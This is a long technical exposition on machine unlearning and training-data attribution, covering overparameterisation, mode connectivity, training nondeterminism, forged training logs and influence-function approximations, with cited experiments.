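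Golatkar and colleagues make the loss convex for the data that may need to be deleted. They first train a network in the ordinary way on "core" data that nobody will ask to remove. They then replace it with a linear approximation around the resulting weights and fit a second set of weights to the users' data with squared error and a penalty on large weights. The loss for the second set is quadratic and strongly convex, so its minimum is unique and has a formula, and one Newton step would remove any user's data exactly. Accuracy on large image datasets stayed close to that of an ordinary network. However, the model was so large that they could not compute or store the Hessian, so they had to approximate the step and bound the information that might remain.

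### Many minima with a convex loss

A convex loss can also have many minima, as it did for the regression model that predicted $y = (a+b)x$. A model is *overparameterised* if many weight settings fit every training example exactly, as is often possible for large networks. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that this causes problems for unlearning even in linear regression.

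Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ and learns by squared error from two examples, the input $(1,0)$ with target 1 and the input $(1,1)$ with target 2. Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights $(1,1)$, which fit both. Deleting the second example leaves the loss $(\theta_1-1)^2$, which is convex and has a minimum at every point with $\theta_1 = 1$, including the original weights. Retraining from zero would never change $\theta_2$, so it would end at $(1,0)$. The original value of $\theta_2$ came entirely from the deleted example, but the loss on the remaining example is zero at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

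The convex methods also fail here. The model fits both examples perfectly, so the gradient of each one's loss is zero and the influence function gives a correction of zero. The Newton step doesn't exist, because the retain set's Hessian has no inverse. Block and colleagues prove that after such a perfect fit, any unlearning method that moves the weights along loss gradients will leave them unchanged, apart from any noise it adds. The theorem covers losses that a perfect fit minimises, such as squared error. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only approaches zero, so its gradients become very small but never reach zero.

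Exact removal is still possible in this case, and quite simple. Block and colleagues show that if training found the smallest weights that fit the data, as gradient descent from zero does, the developer can project them onto the space spanned by the retained inputs. Projecting $(1,1)$ onto the direction $(1,0)$ gives $(1,0)$, the same as retraining. If descent had started from other weights $w_0$, the same argument would give

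$$w_0 + P(\hat w - w_0),$$

where $P$ is the projection. The result does depend on the starting point, but storing one extra vector is enough to account for it.

Block and colleagues extend the idea to linear networks with several layers. The loss is non-convex because the layers' weights multiply one another, but changing only the first layer still gives exactly the smallest linear predictor that fits the retain set. This meets their definition of exact unlearning, which is to recover the simplest model that fits the retained data, but that model may differ from the one a particular training run would have produced. For two-layer networks with non-linear units, they prove only that the unlearned network fits the retain set and uses no more units than there are retained examples.

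They also trained a small non-linear network on points from a sine curve mixed with poisoned points, all at height 1.5, and then tried to remove the poison. After 100 epochs of further training on the clean points alone, the worst error along the curve was 1.85 in the median trial. When they trained the network to do badly on the poisoned points, this error was 27.7. With a practical version of their own method it was 1.07, which was better than the alternatives but still large for a curve of height 1.

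Newton's method can fail even without negative curvature, because trained networks often have many nearly flat directions. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the typical Hessian at the trained weights as having some positive eigenvalues and many zeros, so the Newton step is undefined. Ignoring the exact zeros doesn't solve the problem, because a gradient of 0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.000001 still gives a step of length 1,000. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the result depends heavily on the constant. In their experiments, both fixes could destroy what the network had learned from the retained data. They propose adding a cubic penalty on the distance moved, which adjusts the damping automatically.

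### Are the minima really separate?

With only one weight, the local optima lie in separate bowls, since any route from 1 to −1 must cross the ridge. A network with millions of weights offers many more routes, and research on *mode connectivity* studies paths of low loss between trained networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) traces the first observations to two papers from 2018, which found curved paths of this kind. Kwok and colleagues cite later theory and experiments suggesting that curved paths may connect most or all minima.

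Straight paths are a stricter test. The *barrier* between two networks $w_a$ and $w_b$ is the largest rise in loss along the line between them, compared with a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$B(w_a,w_b) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big(L(\alpha w_a+(1-\alpha)w_b) - \alpha L(w_a)-(1-\alpha)L(w_b)\Big).$$

Two networks are *linearly connected* if the barrier between them is close to zero. A convex loss never has a positive barrier, so two networks with a positive barrier between them do not lie in a common convex basin.

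Loss barriers can be large even between networks that compute the same function. Take a two-layer network with one weight per layer, which multiplies its input by $uv$, and suppose the right multiplier is 1. The weights $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ both give zero loss, as does every point on the curve $uv = 1$ that connects them. The midpoint of the straight line between them is $(5.05, 5.05)$, which multiplies the input by 25.5, so the squared error for an input of 1 is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling the weights in this way can make the barrier arbitrarily large.

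The other familiar symmetry is the order of the units in a layer, which can change without changing the output. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained by SGD from different starts are linearly connected once their units are in matching order. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successful test required a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation and to networks with none. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for more symmetries than reordering and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models. Very wide networks may not need matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the models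 steadily improved the average of two unmatched networks until it performed as well as the originals.

On this evidence, many minima that look separate may be copies of one basin. But Kwok and colleagues' results don't fit this well. Their two networks began with almost identical weights, and reordering the units afterwards did not lower the barrier at all. They acknowledge that a better matching might exist, but think it more likely that the networks had learned different functions.

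Even if every minimum belonged to one connected valley, a developer would still need to know which point in it retraining would reach. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed low-loss paths between unlearned models. One path joined two language models from which the same method had removed a set of news articles. Both came from the same trained model, so it isn't surprising that a path existed. Along it, scores for memory of the deleted articles and for retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of how much the model leaked about the deleted data, for which 0 is ideal, ranged from −100 to 100. Their tests with straight paths also suggest that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently inside from retrained ones.

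## Do a network's weights identify the data that produced them?

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different sets of weights, which makes it hard to measure what one example did to a network. Different datasets can also, at least in principle, lead to almost the same weights, so it is hard for the network's owner to prove that the example is gone.

### How much do runs on the same data differ?

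In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 hundreds of times. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
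| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Accuracy was close to 90% in every case, but any two networks gave different answers for about one test image in ten. The source of the randomness made almost no difference. Changing one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can represent had about the same effect as drawing new random values for all the weights. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch and by more than 10 after the third. A small language model behaved the same way.

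A linear classifier made identical test predictions after every one-bit change to its starting weights. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.28 points. This fits the earlier argument about how differences grow, because the linear classifier's loss is convex and the hidden layer makes it non-convex.

GPU arithmetic can vary between runs because computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. GPU software automatically uses whichever order of operations runs fastest, and that order can change from run to run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect by loading a saved checkpoint and repeating a single training step on the same batch. For a small digit classifier, the resulting weights were about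 $10^{-8}$ apart. For a larger image network that used bfloat16, a less precise number format, the distance reached $6\times10^{-4}$. Turning off the automatic selection removed the error on the same GPU, but results from two different GPU models still differed by about $10^{-6}$. A developer who wants to replay a run exactly therefore needs the original hardware and software as well as the random seeds.

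Randomness can also matter well after the start of training. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting anything vary, and the final accuracies were almost as spread out as when training varied from the start. This is compatible with the early turning point that Kwok and colleagues found, because Kwok and colleagues altered the weights only once, while Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on until the end. Kwok and colleagues were also testing whether two networks reached the same basin, and networks in the same basin can still classify individual images differently. They found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable during further training.

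### What part of the outcome can the data explain?

Suppose someone wants to predict a network's output on a test example from the dataset $D'$ used to train it. Let $f(D')$ be the output of one training run and $\hat f(D')$ the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(D')-f(D'))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(D')-\mathbb{E}[f(D')]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(D')-\mathbb{E}[f(D')])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

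The expectations are over the randomness in training. The cross term is zero because the differences between $f(D')$ and its mean average to zero. A better prediction method can shrink the reducible part, but even complete knowledge of the data can't reduce the irreducible part, which is the variance between runs on identical data.

The one-weight model with a random start shows how large the irreducible error can be. Its output is 1 if the weight ends on the right and −1 if it ends on the left. Deleting the example lowered the share of runs ending on the right from 52.5% to 47.5%, which moves the average output from 0.05 to −0.05. A method that predicts −0.05 for the retrained model has no reducible error, but its average squared error is still about 1. To measure the shift of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, an experimenter would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

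Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by holding every source of randomness fixed, which makes the irreducible error zero. But the measured effect of deleting an example may then have little to do with that example. If a one-bit change alters a tenth of a network's predictions, deleting almost any example might do the same.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated how much of the variation in larger models' outputs comes from the training data and how much from chance. They trained networks on random subsets of a dataset, with several runs per subset. They then divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance of the average output across subsets. The median of this ratio, $\lambda$, was 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It was 0.39 for the language model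 GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, another language model, on a question-answering task. At these medians, chance accounts for 77%, 28% and 16% of the variance in a single run's output.

The ratio also limits how well an attribution method can appear to perform. Even a perfect prediction of the average output has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ with the mean of $R$ runs. For the CIFAR-10 network, this is 0.48 with one run and 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore result from too few retrainings, even if the method is good. Because these subsets differ in many examples, the effect of deleting just one would be even harder to detect.

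### Is one example's effect larger than the noise?

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared the leave-one-out effect with the variation between runs. Their datasets, 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, were small enough to test every example. They ran training ten times with and ten times without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether removing the training image changed the loss on the test image by an amount distinguishable from zero.

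For a two-layer convolutional network with random starting weights, the average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. An effect usually counts as detectable when the p-value is below 0.05. When the starting weights were fixed and only the batch order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. On the digits, with the starting weights still fixed, the average was 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. A small share of image pairs showed a stable effect in most of the experiments.

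The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. The test pairs each of the 50 checkpoints trained with an image with each of the 50 trained without it, and it treats all 2,500 pairs as independent, which makes effects look more certain than they are. It also compares runs from different starting weights, which adds noise that comparing matched runs could remove.

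Averaging over many training runs can reveal an example's effect even when single runs don't. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The predicted leave-one-out outputs had almost no correlation with those of single retrained models. When the outputs were averaged over many runs, however, they differed slightly depending on which example was deleted, and the predictions matched those differences. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of noise to effect. If an example's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the dataset and the noise stays the same, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a stable estimate may need an extremely large number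 of runs.

*LoRIF* (2026) trained the language model GPT2-small 2,550 times to measure the effects of 50 examples, with a training set of only 1,024 passages. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the examples. The 51 models for a given seed shared the same starting weights and batch order.

Matching the runs in this way can reduce the noise. If each output has variance $\sigma^2$ and matched runs have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.99 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 100 compared with independent runs. But matching helps only if training is stable enough for the runs to stay close. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, networks whose starting weights differed by one bit ended up hardly more alike than networks with entirely different starting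 weights, so matching would have helped very little.

### Which examples leave a visible effect?

An example that barely affects a network's answers to other questions may strongly affect its answer about the example itself. The usual *memorisation score*, which comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, measures this effect. For an example with input $x$ and label $y$, it is

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } (x,y)] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } (x,y)],$$

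where the probabilities are over training runs. Suppose a dataset contains an unusual photograph that 95% of networks classify correctly if they trained on it and 5% if they did not. Its score is 0.9, and ten runs of each kind would make the effect obvious. A typical photograph might have probabilities of 99% and 98%, because the other examples already teach the network what it needs. Detecting that score of 0.01 would take over a thousand runs of each kind.

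*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) identifies memorisation as one of two factors that determine how hard a forget set is to unlearn approximately. The other is *entanglement*, where the network represents the forget set and the retain set in similar ways. In experiments that removed sets of 3,000 images from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, approximate methods generally did well when the images had low memorisation scores and much worse when the scores were high. The paper's proposed remedy, RUM, divides the forget set into groups of images with similar scores and unlearns one group at a time. Finding the scores takes a lot of computation, though, because they measure what retraining would do.

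*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) treats examples the model has not memorised as trivially unlearned, because its predictions would be the same without them. That is reasonable if only the predictions matter, but exact unlearning also applies to the weights. Memorisation also doesn't affect the compute needed to retrain from scratch, which is the same whether the removed photograph is unusual or typical.

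Low memorisation also makes a deletion hard to confirm. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compares ten models trained on a full financial dataset with ten exactly retrained without one year of it, for each of 100 combinations of model type, year and data split. When the original models had memorised a lot, as with a crisis year, the two groups had clearly different losses on the deleted data. When they had memorised little, the losses overlapped, even though the retrained models had never seen that data. An auditor who finds no difference therefore can't tell whether the data was deleted.

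### How can different data give the same weights?

Thudi and colleagues consider an owner who wants to claim that a model was never trained on some example $x^*$, without retraining it. The owner gives an auditor a training log that lists every checkpoint and the batch used to reach the next one. To verify a step, the auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed batch, and accepts the result if it lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the next checkpoint, to allow for rounding errors.

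SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have the same average. In a one-weight model, a batch whose examples have gradients of 3 and 5 moves the weight as far as one with gradients of 1 and 7, because both average 4. The owner can therefore look for a substitute without $x^*$ for every logged batch that contains it, and leave the checkpoints unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The forged log records a training run without $x^*$ that ends at the original weights.

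They prove that large batches make suitable substitutes more likely. If the update from a single random example has total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability that it lies $\varepsilon$ or more from its mean $\mu$:

$$\Pr\big[\lVert \bar g_b - \mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

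Two batches that are both within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so one can replace the other. As $b$ grows, the probability that this substitution works at every step approaches 1.

The guarantee is weak for realistic batches. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 1{,}000$, it gives a probability of about 90% for one step but only about 0.003% for 100 consecutive steps. To show that forging is possible for any tolerance, Thudi and colleagues assume that the owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data. Even then, the theorem guarantees a forgery only for some larger dataset that contains the owner's original one.

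They also tried forging on a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the other training images and kept the batch whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about $10^{-6}$.

Because training logs can be forged, an ordinary log can't prove a deletion any more than the final weights can. Thudi and colleagues also argue that forging makes any definition of unlearning based on the weights contradict itself, since the same weights would count as both learned and unlearned. This objection is weaker against a definition that compares distributions, because a forged log shows that training without $x^*$ *could* have produced these weights, but not how likely that was. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could select batches with probabilities that reproduce the original distribution. But the owner would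 need to know which weights training *with* $x^*$ produces, whereas honest retraining draws its batches without that knowledge.

### How hard is forging in practice?

Forging a step with no error may be impossible for real networks. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given step, and these conditions held at every checkpoint it tested. An auditor with the original hardware, software and seeds could therefore demand an exact match.

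Without the original hardware, the auditor has to allow some error. Suliman and colleagues argue that a forgery is convincing only if its error is no larger than the rounding error they measured. When existing attacks had to replace every example in a batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times too large in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times too large in bfloat16. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was easier. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than rounding error, though it varied greatly with the example and the stage of training. Examples with a low loss were the easiest to replace because their gradients are small. Replacement was harder early in training, when gradients are large and good substitutes are rare.

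Setting the tolerance is also difficult. An auditor who sees errors of $10^{-8}$ on one GPU might adopt that as the limit, and then reject a genuine log from another GPU whose steps differ by $10^{-6}$. A looser limit would make forgery easier.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that forging examples, whose gradients match a target to within $\varepsilon$, occupy a very small volume of the input space. This volume is of order $\varepsilon$ for linear regression and usually much less for data with many dimensions, so a random example is very unlikely to work. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. But Thudi and colleagues' attack builds its batches from ordinary training images, and there are so many possible batches that even a tiny fraction may include some good matches. The evidence that existing searches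 fail comes mainly from Suliman and colleagues' measurements, and a better search could succeed.

Another defence is to stop the owner from choosing the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, with random batch selection that an auditor can verify. The owner therefore cannot search for convenient substitute batches.

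People who can only query a model have much less evidence about its training data. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), no existing verification method is both accurate and widely applicable. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models and found none that provided verifiable evidence of deletion while also forgetting well, preserving other abilities and resisting privacy attacks. Its own method trains the model to respond differently to deleted and retained text, and hides this difference from ordinary users while letting an auditor with internal access see it. The difference is evidence that the owner ran the procedure, but the owner has to use the deleted text to create it, and a model retrained from scratch would not contain this added signal.

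## Can influence functions trace one example through a trained network?

Retraining a network many times can reveal what one example did, but that takes far more computation than simply retraining without it. The influence function is the best-known attempt to predict the effect from a single trained model. For weights $\hat w$, it predicts that deleting example $z$ will change the loss on a test example $z'$ by about

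$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w; z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w; z).$$

To rank all training examples by their effect on one prediction, an investigator can compute $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z')$ once and take its inner product with each example's gradient.

The derivation assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, that training reached a minimum, and that the loss has only one minimum. Networks usually violate all three assumptions. Their losses have the flat directions, negative curvature and multiple minima already described, and developers commonly stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting.

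### Making the inverse exist

Koh and Liang dealt with the missing inverse by *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $H$ by replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a step of length 1,000 in a direction with curvature 0.000001 shrinks to about 1. In a direction with curvature 1, the step shrinks by only 0.1%.

A small $\lambda$ doesn't help with an eigenvalue of −0.25, because the sum is still negative and the correction heads for a ridge instead of a valley. Many researchers therefore also replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear in the weights:

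$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top\, C_i\, J_i.$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $C_i$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues for either loss. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by $uv$. With input 1, target 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian at $u = v = 0.5$ has eigenvalues −0.25 and 0.75. The Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, and damping makes the zero eigenvalue positive.

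The matrix is still too large to invert directly. A single dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximations (K-FAC) treat the layers as independent and describe each one with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In this layer, each would have a million entries. K-FAC introduces an error by replacing an average of products with a product of averages. For example, if a layer has one input and one output gradient, and both equal 1 on half the examples and 3 on the other half, the average product of their squares is 41, but the product of their average squares is 25. More data does not remove this error. A refinement called EK-FAC re-estimates the eigenvalues but keeps the same basic structure.

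Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of the inverse and a gradient in many small steps. This method needs no assumptions about the structure of the matrix, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that it can take thousands of iterations. Stopping after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations, this is 0.1, a hundred times the $\lambda$ in the example above.

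### What the repaired formula estimates

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with leave-one-out retraining. The estimates often did not match the retraining results, and their accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the method of approximating the inverse, and the test example. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning were fragile.

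Bae and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that the repaired formula is a fairly accurate estimate of the result of a modified form of continued training, rather than of retraining. Because the formula describes small changes around $\hat w$, it corresponds more naturally to training that resumes from $\hat w$ than to training from the original random weights. Damping is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from $\hat w$. If the original training stopped early, resuming it would also improve the fit to all the other examples, regardless of the deletion. To exclude that improvement, they replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's current predictions.

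They call the result the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For one deletion it is

$$\arg\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(w,x_i),\, f(\hat w,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(w;z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2,$$

where $f(w,x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$. The *Bregman divergence* $D_i$ measures how far a new output $y$ is from the current output $\hat y$:

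$$D_i(y,\hat y) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(\hat y) - \nabla \ell_i(\hat y)^\top (y-\hat y).$$

For squared error, this is the squared difference between the two outputs. The first term therefore keeps the predictions on the training data from changing much, the second raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values.

This can be very different from unlearning. The earlier linear model fits two examples with weights $(1,1)$, and retraining it from zero without the second example gives $(1,0)$. For squared error, the deleted example's contributions to the first two terms of the PBRF cancel because the model already fits it perfectly. The rest is smallest at $(1,1)$, so the PBRF leaves the weights unchanged. The damped influence function also predicts no change, so it estimates the PBRF perfectly without unlearning the example.

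### Where the error comes from

Bae and colleagues split the difference between the influence estimate and retraining into five parts, by changing one feature of the retraining experiment at a time:

- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and resuming from the trained ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from adding the penalty on distance.
- The *non-convergence gap* comes from replacing the training loss with the penalty on changed predictions.
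- The *linearisation error* comes from replacing the PBRF with its linear approximation.
- The *solver error* comes from approximating the inverse.

They deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. When they retrained from the start, they used the original initial weights and kept the original batch order for as long as the original run had lasted.

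| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Dense network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

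The outputs have different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. In each of the three networks, the first three gaps are much larger than the two approximation errors. These five components can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the total difference. The warm-start gap may also include instability unrelated to the deletion, like that measured by Summers and Dinneen.

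For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The estimates' correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. Twenty deletions are too few to measure a correlation precisely, since chance alone would often produce values of 0.2 or more in either direction, but the difference between the two ranges is far too large to be due to chance.

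Much of the mismatch with resumed training came from the extra training itself. Bae and colleagues resumed training twice from the same weights, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the results. Across four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single resumed run.

The formula also becomes less reliable for large forget sets. When Bae and colleagues deleted a larger share of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and stronger penalties on large weights reduced all five parts.

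The solver error looks negligible in these experiments, but a better solver can still improve predictions considerably. *Better Training Data Attribution* introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterative method and needs only a few hundred iterations. The paper evaluates it with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Experimenters retrain a network on many random subsets of the data and predict each network's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Single-model ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On a small convolutional network, averaged ASTRA scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

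The two results are compatible. Bae and colleagues ran a carefully tuned iterative solver for thousands of steps, whereas EK-FAC's simplifications are especially crude for convolutional layers. The LDS also averages the retrained outputs over random seeds, which removes much of the noise between runs. But each subset in these tests contained half the training data, so a score of 0.6 shows the method can predict the effects of large changes to the dataset, which are easier to measure than the effect of deleting one example.

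The same experiments suggest that damping discards useful information. It suppresses the directions of low curvature, which mattered a great deal. Keeping only the directions of high curvature lowered the scores.

### Can the formula do without convexity?

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* derives influence functions in a way that doesn't require a unique minimum. It starts from the exact derivative of the final weights with respect to the weight on one example, which an investigator can find by differentiating through the whole training run. As SGD continues with a suitably shrinking learning rate, this derivative approaches

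$$H^{+}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w; z) + r_0.$$

The *pseudoinverse* $H^+$ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. The remainder $r_0$ lies in the flat directions and generally depends on the path training took.

The proof assumes that SGD converges fast enough to a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions there. These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity. If training ends at a saddle point, the derivative grows without limit. In a test on the concrete-strength data, the correlation between the changes predicted by the influence function and by the full derivative rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions had hardly any effect on the measured outputs. However, exact unlearning also covers the weights, where $r_0$ could still hold a trace of the deleted example.

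A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, and deleting the example may be too large a change for the derivative to predict the result. In the earlier one-weight model with ten examples, the influence function gives the correct derivative at the trained weight, but retraining without the tenth example leads to the other minimum.

The paper's other derivation treats the trained weights as a random draw from a distribution that strongly favours low loss. In the limit where all the probability lies on the global minima, adding the influence correction to each draw is the best smooth way, for small changes, to imitate draws made without the example. The proof assumes that the example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes cases where deleting it would leave some of these minima with lower training loss than others.

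The distributional approach also changes what counts as influence. In a small regression problem, deleting one example moved the average prediction more than any other deletion did. Deleting a different example barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A method that tracks only averages would miss this second effect, which exact unlearning has to reproduce because its definition compares whole distributions.

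### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They let the weights wander at random around their trained values and record the loss on every example of interest. If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together, the two are related. The wandering weights follow the distribution

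$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w;z_i) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the process pulls them back towards $\hat w$. Giving example $z$ slightly more weight changes the average loss on $z'$ at a rate of

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(w;z),\,\ell(w;z')\big).$$

Near an ordinary minimum, this reduces to the damped influence function. If the total loss is roughly quadratic with Hessian $H_\Sigma$, the weights have covariance $(H_\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}$. To first order, the covariance of the losses on $z$ and $z'$ is then $\nabla\ell(\hat w;z)^\top(H_\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w;z')$. Away from such a minimum, the covariance also depends on features of the loss that a quadratic approximation omits.

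In practice, the method runs SGD with added noise and a pull towards $\hat w$. On networks retrained on subsets of CIFAR-10, its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly better for small datasets and slightly worse for large ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster on these networks, which had around two million weights. For the largest language models in the Pythia family, the covariance method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC when scoring 400 passages against 18 prompts. At that size, Kreer and colleagues compared only the computing resources used, because retraining the models to check the predictions would have required too many. In retraining tests on a language model with 14 million weights, the method did worse than EK-FAC.

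They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights properly. The choice of $\gamma$ also determines what the method measures, because it sets which weights count as near the trained model. Like the PBRF, the method describes the weights near one trained network and doesn't predict where a new training run would end.

### Why can TRAK rank examples despite large errors?

TRAK, a popular method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the computation needed to estimate influence by approximating in three steps. It treats the network's output as linear in the weights near $\hat w$. It then compresses each example's gradient from $d$ numbers, one per weight, to $k$ random combinations of them. Finally, it applies a leave-one-out approximation similar to the formula for deleting an example from a linear regression. The full method also averages over several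 trained networks and sets small scores to zero.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out the error from each step. It finds that an example's influence on the prediction for its own input is of order $B^2/n$, where $B$ is the length of the true weight vector. This is about $B$ times its influence on an unrelated test example, which is of order $B/n$.

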